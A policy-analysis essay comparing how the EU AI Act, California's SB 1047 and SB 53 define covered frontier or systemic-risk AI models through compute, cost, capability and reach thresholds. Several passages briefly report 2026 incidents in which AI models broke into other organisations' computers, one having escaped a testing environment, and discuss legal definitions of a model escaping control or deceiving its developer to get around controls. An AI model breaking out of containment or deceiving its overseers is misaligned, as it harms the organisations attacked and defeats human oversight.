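The Commission changed the threshold easily, moving it tenfold in about three months without amending the Act. However, the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the definition authoritatively. A provider that relies on being below 10^23 knows how the Commission intends to enforce the law, which is very useful, but not how a court would read it.

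### What makes a model a systemic risk

The category of systemic-risk models relies on the term "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This is close to the British government's 2023 wording for frontier AI. Both definitions are relative, so a model's status depends on what other companies have released.

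Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on a model. For example, a model that made it much easier to attack hospital computers anywhere could pose a systemic risk, but a bug that affects one hospital would not.

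The European Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change over time. This keeps the category small and focused on frontier models, but it also means that a model can stop having high-impact capabilities without changing, because better models appear. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025, it can still do so in 2027, when it may be far behind the most advanced models.

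*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers from the European Commission, gives a decent defence of the relative test on the grounds that the most advanced models may bring new risks because they push the state of the art. Nobody has yet seen what those models can do in real-world use, whereas governments and companies have had time to prepare for older ones. This argument works for unforeseen risks, but an absolute test would be better for a known danger against which no defence exists.

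### What 10^25 does and does not do

Article 51 provides two ways into the category. Both are on the European Commission's page for *Article 51*, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, after a round of amendments that left the number in place:

- the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks"; or
- the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

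The EU AI Act uses training compute only as evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has them if developers used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A model can therefore exceed this threshold without belonging in the systemic-risk category, or belong there despite using less compute.

If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations equals the best on the market, it has high-impact capabilities by definition, so Article 51 classifies it as a systemic-risk model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, its provider must comply from the moment the model meets that condition. But when the Commission wrote the guidelines, it had not adopted the official tools and benchmarks for determining whether a model does. Until it adopts them, the guidelines state, a provider must notify the Commission only if a model crosses the compute threshold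 or results from certain modifications of an existing model. The provider in this example would have all the duties of the category except notification, but it would probably carry on as an ordinary provider until the Commission noticed.

The compute presumption is easily mistaken for the definition of a systemic-risk model. The European Commission labels the capability route the "compute threshold condition" in its answers to common questions, although the explanation beneath the label is accurate. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes a systemic-risk model as one that meets a high compute threshold or that the Commission has designated. This is a reasonable guide to what a client needs to check, but as a statement of the law it omits the capability test that the threshold is meant to stand in for.

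### Telling the Commission

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the threshold or, if earlier, after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. For example, a company that decides on 1 March to train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations should notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps months before there is a model to test.

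If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking the model's training compute. A model planned at 9 × 10^24 operations would reach the threshold after about 10^24 more. Training after release counts towards the total, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life. The notification must give the total to two significant figures and describe how the company calculated it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. Fines under this part of the Act are capped at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

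### What a rebuttal has to show

A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the European Commission. Under *Article 52*, as given on the Commission's website, it must demonstrate with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

A provider's most direct argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risk is by definition specific to those capabilities. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or for forecasts if the model does not exist yet. It strongly advises providers to add other evidence of capability, such as the model's design and size, the amount and quality of its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once. The Commission then judges whether the evidence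 "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the 10^25 threshold, so a provider with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has an easier case than one with a model at 10^26.

A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train an inefficiently designed model that scores well below the leaders on a broad set of tests would have a good case against its classification as a systemic-risk model. The developer of a very large model that only generates video might also have a good case, although the Commission has not given that example.

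A provider can also accept that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not let providers base this argument on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because in its view the risk is still there and the provider has to keep managing it. That is sensible, since a safeguard can fail or a provider can remove it. But it leaves providers with little to argue, because if systemic risk comes from high-impact capabilities and safeguards do not count, it is hard to think of a model that has the capabilities but not the risk.

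A provider that contests the presumption must still meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

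A provider makes its case when it notifies the Commission, which compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. A model that was at the frontier then may be mediocre two years later. Article 52 lets the provider of a model that the Commission has designated ask for a reassessment after six months, but it has no matching procedure for a model that entered the category through its compute. Models can therefore stay in the category after they have fallen behind the frontier.

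The word "exceptionally" also makes sense only if most models above 10^25 are near the frontier. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Tens of models cannot all be the "most advanced" in any ordinary sense of the phrase. Unless the Commission uses its power to change the threshold, it will have to accept rebuttals routinely or regulate many models that are not near the frontier as if they were.

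### Designating models below the line

The Commission can also bring a model into the category by decision, whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account. The copy in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute, for which the Commission may substitute the estimated cost, time or energy of training. The remaining criteria are:

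- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market; and
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex sets no weights for these criteria and no minimum for most of them. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment". Hart would have recognised this as legal discretion, and it covers the cases that a threshold misses.

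Reach is the only criterion for which the annex sets a number. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption supports putting the model in the systemic-risk category, but the Commission must still decide whether to do so, unlike with the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations.

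It is unclear whether reach alone could justify designation. Article 51 allows designation for capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that it could. In 2024 the European Commission also listed reach among the reasons why models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks, along with scalability and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory or a way to carry out long tasks). But Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which a widely used but mediocre model lacks. A provider challenging a designation based only on its number of users would presumably start with that definition.

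A designated provider must comply from the day the Commission informs it of the decision. If the provider asks for reassessment, it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### Measuring capability and reach

Parameters and operations are easy to count, but measuring "high-impact capabilities" and "reach" requires a method. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, ran a pool of outside experts to work on such methods. According to the European Commission (2025), the pool produced six reports and informed the guidelines. One of the six reports is the study of compute thresholds by Erben and colleagues. The reports advise the Commission but do not bind it.

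Hobbhahn and colleagues' method for the Joint Research Centre measures capability using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so one or a few numbers can replace a long list of scores. A statistical technique called principal component analysis produces these numbers by finding the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. A regulator would then compare each new model with a reference model and review the comparison every six months.

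Suppose, as a simplified example, that the analysis gives equal weight to three benchmarks and measures each score in standard deviations above the average model. The reference model scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, for a total of 2.7. A new model scores 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, for a total of 3.0. It would count as matching the reference even though it did worse on the second benchmark. The result would be the same whether the developer had used 10^25 operations or a tenth of that.

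Comparing models with a reference model would cover those whose ability comes from better data, better algorithms or further training that uses little compute after the main run, which a compute threshold misses. It would also exclude models that used a lot of compute but gained little ability from it. This approach follows the wording of Article 3(64), because the reference model can represent "the most advanced models" and can be updated at each six-monthly review as those models change.

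However, a single scale can miss a model that is dangerous in only one area. A model that scores 2.5 on a hacking benchmark and exactly average on the other two has a total of 2.5, which is below the reference, although it may be the most dangerous of the three. A regulator could add separate tests for particular dangers, but each one would make the method less simple. Benchmarks also require a model that exists, and a developer planning a run can forecast its scores much less confidently than its compute. If the reference changes every six months, a company could start training under one standard and finish under another. Frequent changes would track a moving frontier better but make planning considerably harder.

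*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines how many people use a model. Reach matters because a rare fault occurs more often in a widely used model. If a modest chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million and has 100 million conversations a day, it does so about 100 times a day. A far more powerful model with the same fault rate and 10,000 conversations a day does so about once every 100 days. Neither training compute nor benchmarks measure this difference.

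A model's reach is hard to count. One registered business user might be a two-person shop, and another a bank that offers the model to ten million customers. If a developer lets anyone download a model, most of its users may never register. Reach also becomes known only after release, so it is a good reason to reassess a model that has become popular, but it cannot replace a test that prompts precautions during training.

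The benchmark method and the study of reach cover different omissions. Benchmarks would identify a small, very capable model that few people use, while user numbers would identify a weaker model built into a popular messaging service. The Act allows for both through the "indicators and benchmarks" in Article 51 and the criteria in Annex XIII, but the Commission does not seem to consider this urgent. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the Commission had given systemic-risk criteria a low priority for the year.

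### Enforcement since August 2026

These definitions have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone or demand information under them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The scientific panel, whose experts can send the Commission a qualified alert, was still new at that point. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the 60-member panel had recently held its first meeting.

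The criteria for who is covered had not changed by May 2026, when the European Commission's publication page listed no version of the guidelines later than that of 18 July 2025. A client note, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives the guidelines two dates in 2026 but describes the same threshold of 10^23, so the new dates are probably mistakes. The Commission's AI Office did add answers to common questions in 2026. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has mostly relied on technical talks with companies and expects to use formal powers when those fall short.

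The AI Office quickly began using its enforcement powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties, so the AI Office already treats the two categories differently in practice. In September a Commission spokesman told reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

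The Commission also confirmed in October that it had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connects the requests to incidents over the summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. At least one of the models had escaped from a testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers such a model. The dispute concerns when a model counts as being on the market, which is when the exception at the end of Article 3(63) stops applying. The 10^25 threshold has little bearing on it, since it is clear without the threshold that these companies build advanced models.

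Less is publicly known about the use of the procedures meant to correct the compute threshold. The Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement does not mention any designation or successful rebuttal. Its page for providers, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, explains how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment but does not name a model that has been through either process. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets. Such a list would show which models are in the category, but not necessarily how they came to be classified that way. A provider may have tried to rebut the presumption in private, since the Commission has to protect confidential business information. But the Commission has not publicly confirmed a case in which evidence about a model's capabilities overrode the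 compute threshold.

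## "Covered model" in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required the developers of very large AI models to take precautions against disasters such as biological attacks. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024, and the California legislature passed it at the end of August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions. The first and last both include the figure of 10^26 operations, but the test that accompanied it changed completely.

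### From a capability test to a cost test

The February version combined a compute threshold with a capability criterion. Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a newsletter article from the week the bill came out, quotes the definition, which covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" or one that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "similar general capability".

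Hyperdimensional objected that this capability criterion would eventually cover startups that had never spent much on training, because developers of open models, which anyone can download, were matching GPT-3.5 almost weekly with a small fraction of its parameters. It also called the further clause baffling, because the bill did not define the "relevant threshold" or explain what a model's capability had to be similar to.

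The words "in 2024" in the compute threshold were left over from earlier edits, and Wiener agreed to delete them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The year has a clearer purpose in the alternative test in the 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). That test covers any model trained with enough compute to match or beat what more than 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. This standard would have stayed fixed, whereas the EU's standard of "high-impact capabilities" rises as the best models improve. If better techniques let a developer reach the 2024 level in 2028 with only 10^25 operations, the bill would have covered that model.

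The April version also included a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. One way to show this was to establish that the model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly had no such capability. The bill could therefore cover a small model or exempt a large one based on its capabilities.

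Wiener's amendment of 5 June, shown in the California Legislature's text of that date, removed the capability alternative and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains the change as a response to critics who feared that the bill would come to cover smaller developers. Wiener had announced the cost test at a town hall, where he said "we're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The bill's sponsors had already estimated in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the covered models would cost more than $100 million to train.

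An amendment removed the exemption later that month. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a catch-22, because developers had to judge what a model could do before training it but could find out only by training it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the timing confusing in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It added that exempting some models made little sense in a bill that treated advanced models as "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold".

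| Version | Which newly trained models it covered | Exemption for harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar capability | Yes |
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or performance equal to what that bought in 2024 | Yes |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Yes |
| 3 September (final) | The same until 2027, when a state agency would reset the number of operations | No |

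### The final wording

The final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, rather than from what it paid. Some heavily fine-tuned versions of covered models also counted.

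This dealt with several of the problems that a threshold in dollars creates. Only the compute used for training counted, so there was no need to argue about salaries. A company would get the same figure whether it owned or rented its chips, and would know it before training began. But the bill did not specify how to average the prices of different chips, and left the developer to make a reasonable assessment. That choice could determine whether a model crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, relays a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in early 2024, which is below the threshold, or $110 million on the older A100 chips, which is above it.

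From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold every year. It would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as likely to cause serious harm, what thresholds the federal government used, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. If the agency adopted no regulation, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 operations. An earlier draft gave the job to a new Frontier Model Division, which Wiener removed after complaints about overhead, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with consumer prices.

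### How the two tests move apart

As computing gets cheaper, a compute threshold applies to developers with less money, while a cost threshold exempts ever larger models. The two thresholds are equivalent only when 10^18 operations cost one dollar.

The table starts from Clark's estimate of $70 million and assumes that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, the rate Erben and colleagues cite. It leaves out the inflation adjustment, which would weaken the cost test slightly more.

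| Start of training | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $38 million | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $21 million | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $12 million | 8.6 × 10^26 |

Suppose a developer starts training a model in 2026 with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the compute threshold. At 2026 prices the run costs about $77 million, which is below the cost threshold, so the bill does not cover the model. The same run in 2024 would have cost $140 million, and the bill would have covered the model even though it would be no more capable or dangerous.

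A model could pass the cost test but fail the compute test only if computing were more expensive. At the A100 price, a training run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations costs about $105 million, which is enough to pass the cost test, but it falls just short of the compute threshold.

Because a model had to pass both tests, the harder one determined whether it was covered, and on these figures the cost test was harder from the beginning. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote that the 10^26 requirement was effectively "dead" and that a law which had strengthened over time would now weaken. But he expected little practical damage, because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and a developer that spent less would be so far behind them that it could have claimed the exemption anyway. His view is reasonable if only the most advanced models are dangerous, but less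 reassuring if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability.

The cost test also undermined the agency's power to update the definition. The Assembly committee wanted that power partly because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing a catastrophe. But if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 in 2027, the bill would have covered no more models, because a run of that size would have cost only about $3 million. By then $100 million would have bought about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, so the agency could have changed the bill's scope only by raising the threshold above that level, which would have narrowed it. The committee saw part of the problem, and noted that the legislature might have to change the cost figure if 10^26 operations became cheap and such models proved dangerous. It also presented the fixed $100 million as a reassurance to the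 bill's critics. The fixed figure let startups be certain they were exempt, but it also prevented the state from extending the law without another vote.

### What covered developers had to prevent

Compute and cost determined who had duties under SB 1047, and a separate definition, "critical harm", determined what those duties were for. It had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
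- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it; and
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The harm counted only if a covered model, or a version derived from one, had caused or "materially enabled" it. Harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The definition would thus exclude harm from a model that repeated a well-known recipe for a poison, but Calvin explains that it would include harm from one that pieced together instructions for a bioweapon from obscure virology papers.

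Earlier versions of the bill used the term "hazardous capability", which depended on whether a harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this test might excuse a robot's stabbing spree, since the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers had to write the protocol and do the assessment even for a huge model that turned out to be harmless, but not for a small model that could help someone build a weapon. The bill's whistleblower protections went a little further, because employees of a covered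 developer could report a dangerous model even if it was not a covered model.

This arrangement used easily measured quantities where a company needed certainty and left the judgement about danger until there was a model to test. It is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend and, like that filter, misses dangerous models below the threshold.

Once the cost test had excluded small companies, the second definition became the larger worry for developers of open models. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that "critical harm" was ambiguous and covered every future use of a model. It also objected that the bill would make large open models hard to develop, because their developers would have to prevent others from modifying them dangerously. Amendments in August narrowed a developer's responsibility to harms that its own conduct caused or materially enabled,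 and required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". They also limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. These changes addressed much of the complaint, but a company still cannot take back a published model if someone makes it dangerous. The conflict was about future models, since even Llama 3.1 405B was well below the threshold.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and directed much of his criticism at the definition. The argument in Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, runs roughly as follows:

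1. SB 1047 covers only the largest and most expensive models.
2. Size and cost do not track danger, because smaller, specialised models may turn out to be equally or more dangerous.
3. The bill would therefore give the public a "false sense of security".
4. It ignores whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, yet puts strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system.
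5. Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI is developing, and should keep pace with it.

Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight, but his reply was mainly about the alternative, voluntary promises by AI companies. He argued, as Courthouse News reports, that nobody can enforce these promises and that they "rarely work out well for the public". This is a good reason to want some law, but it does not defend the bill's choice of which models to cover. Mowshowitz addressed the argument directly in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He read the passage on small models as a complaint that the bill did not go far enough, and thought it hopeless to let companies develop unsafe systems and then try to restrict what people did with them. Ari Kagan, who worked for one of the sponsors, had made a similar point at Wiener's town hall, saying that terrorist attacks are already illegal and that this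 does not stop a terrorist from using a powerful model to plan one.

The claim about scope is correct. Because of the June amendments, the final text covered no model that cost less than $100 million to train. The old capability alternative would have covered some smaller models, and the exemption would have excluded large harmless ones. Both would have partly answered Newsom's objections, but Wiener had already removed them. The capability alternative would not have solved the problem of specialised models, though, because it relied on benchmarks of general performance, on which a model trained only to design proteins would do badly.

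Newsom's claim that small models may be dangerous is plausible, and the same worry presumably explains why President Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. California could have copied that threshold. But Newsom gave no example or evidence, although he wanted regulation to be based on both. Even if a few small models were dangerous, that would not show that size is irrelevant. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the sort of company SB 1047 was aimed at.

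The weakest step in Newsom's argument is the claim that the bill would create a false sense of security. If a law leaves out some dangerous models, the natural remedy is to add them, and a veto leaves the large ones unregulated too. People might have relaxed too much after the bill passed. The Assembly committee called it "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of possible human extinction, which promised too much for a bill that covered no existing model. But Newsom did not show that this effect would outweigh the benefit of the bill's precautions.

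His point about use is right for many harms. A model that screens job applicants needs different rules from one that writes advertisements, largely regardless of their size. But the point works poorly for critical harm, because a general model that can help with a bioweapon can do so whatever its developer sells it for. The bill also required the developer to manage a short list of extreme risks from the model as a whole, rather than regulating each basic function of a large system.

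Thad Kousser, a political scientist, gave KQED a simpler explanation for the veto. Lobbyists on both sides had pressed the governor's office for a month, few people in Sacramento could predict the bill's effects, and a veto may just have seemed safer. That would not make Newsom's reasons wrong, and his demand for a law that keeps pace with the technology is stronger than he made it sound. He did not mention that the agency would reset the compute threshold every year, which seems to meet that demand. But the $100 million condition would have prevented the agency from covering the smaller models that worried him.

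## "Frontier model" in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a working group for advice on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published their final report in June 2025, after Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had passed the state Senate.

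### The California Report on thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value, and anyone above that value gets more scrutiny. American banking law, for example, applies a threshold to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. For AI, the report compares four kinds of quantity.

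| Kind | Example for AI | Similar rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Partial exemption from keeping injury logs for firms with ten or fewer workers |
| Cost | Training compute | Air-pollution permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage a year |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
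| Impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

Bommasani and colleagues would decide what a law covers by starting from its purpose. Legislators who want to spare startups can use headcount or revenue, and those who want to prevent misuse can use tests of the relevant abilities. The researchers would then ask when the chosen quantity can be known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The working group cited earlier AI policy in New York when it warned that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

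It advised using compute, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter and never alone. It was more skeptical of ordinary measures of company size, which could miss small firms with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch huge firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft, agreed that compute combined with other measures was preferable for now. SB 53 ended up with both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so it followed the advice on compute and partly ignored the advice on company size.

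### Who SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. A September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), sets out its definitions, which build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes.
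- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

If a company pre-trains a general model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run planned to be that large, but most of its duties arise only when it releases a model.

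Unlike the EU's "high-impact capabilities", the definition has no relative element, so a model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier model in California however far it falls behind newer models. The definition also almost certainly excludes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which the governor's working group named as an example of a frontier model in March 2025, before the law passed. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this 32-billion-parameter model would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, more than 14 times the largest data set in the European Commission's sample.

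The law's duties fall into two tiers.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers who work on safety | Yes | Yes |
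| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |

The main duty under SB 53 is to publish a frontier AI framework. In it, a company describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't set a standard that these practices must meet, but the company has to follow the framework it publishes.

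### How the bill narrowed in the summer of 2025

The July version of SB 53 defined "large developer" but not "frontier model". According to the Assembly committee's analysis of 16 July, a large developer was anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties applied to its foundation models generally. For example, a developer that had trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later released another trained with 10^24 would have had to publish a transparency report for the smaller model too. The final text does not require this, because later amendments excluded models below the compute threshold.

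In July, the committee proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, the figure was $500 million. The same round of changes dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to revise the definition. The Assembly committee wrote that the legislature had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while Anthropic supported the bill.

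The September text broadened the definition of catastrophic risk in some ways and narrowed it in others. The July definition had referred to a separate list of "dangerous capabilities", which the September text moved into the definition itself.

| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding falls in share value |
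| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | Frontier models only |

Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The July wording on cyberattacks would have covered an attack on a power grid by a criminal who used a model as an assistant. In the final version, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs closely may fall outside the definition. A fraud that used a model to steal $2 billion through thousands of small thefts was plausibly a "scheme" under the earlier wording, but may not be a "single incident" under the final version.

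The amendments further narrowed the list of reportable incidents. The July version required companies to report any theft of a foundation model's weights (its parameters). In the final text, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is reportable in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control also counts only if somebody is hurt. A company must still report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 would probably not have been reportable unless they involved such deception or far more serious harm. This seems a lot to lose for the sake of certainty, since a stolen model is most worth reporting before anyone uses it to hurt people.

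### Capability, catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The first version of SB 1047 used a capability criterion to help decide which models it covered. SB 53 uses capability only to describe the dangers that covered developers have to manage. The final definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to harm on the scale shown above by doing one of these things:

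- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from lawful activity by the federal government or from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

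A large frontier developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state therefore sets the compute threshold but leaves the capability thresholds to the company. This division is sensible while nobody agrees on the right tests, and it avoids the catch-22 that the California Chamber of Commerce had complained of in SB 1047. But the law doesn't cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations even if tests show it is dangerous, whereas the EU can act on such evidence regardless of training compute.

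"Catastrophic risk" and the EU's "systemic risk" therefore have different legal functions. A provider in the EU can contest its model's classification by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk, but a frontier developer in California cannot lose that status by showing that its model is harmless. The two terms also cover different harms. If thousands of employers used products built on one model, and it quietly rejected qualified disabled applicants, that could be a systemic risk, because the EU definition includes effects on fundamental rights that spread through other firms' products. It could not be a catastrophic risk, because it would involve no deaths, property damage or single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that American and European terms for the most advanced models are not synonymous; the risks attached to those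 terms differ at least as much.

California's list is easier to apply because a company can ask whether a model might help kill more than 50 people with a nerve agent. The EU's wording covers harms its drafters did not list, but it leads to arguments over what counts as a significant effect on society.

### Regulating the company

The revenue test bases part of the law's coverage on the company rather than the model it made. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go much further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025). They argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses, partly because legal triggers based on a model's properties go out of date.

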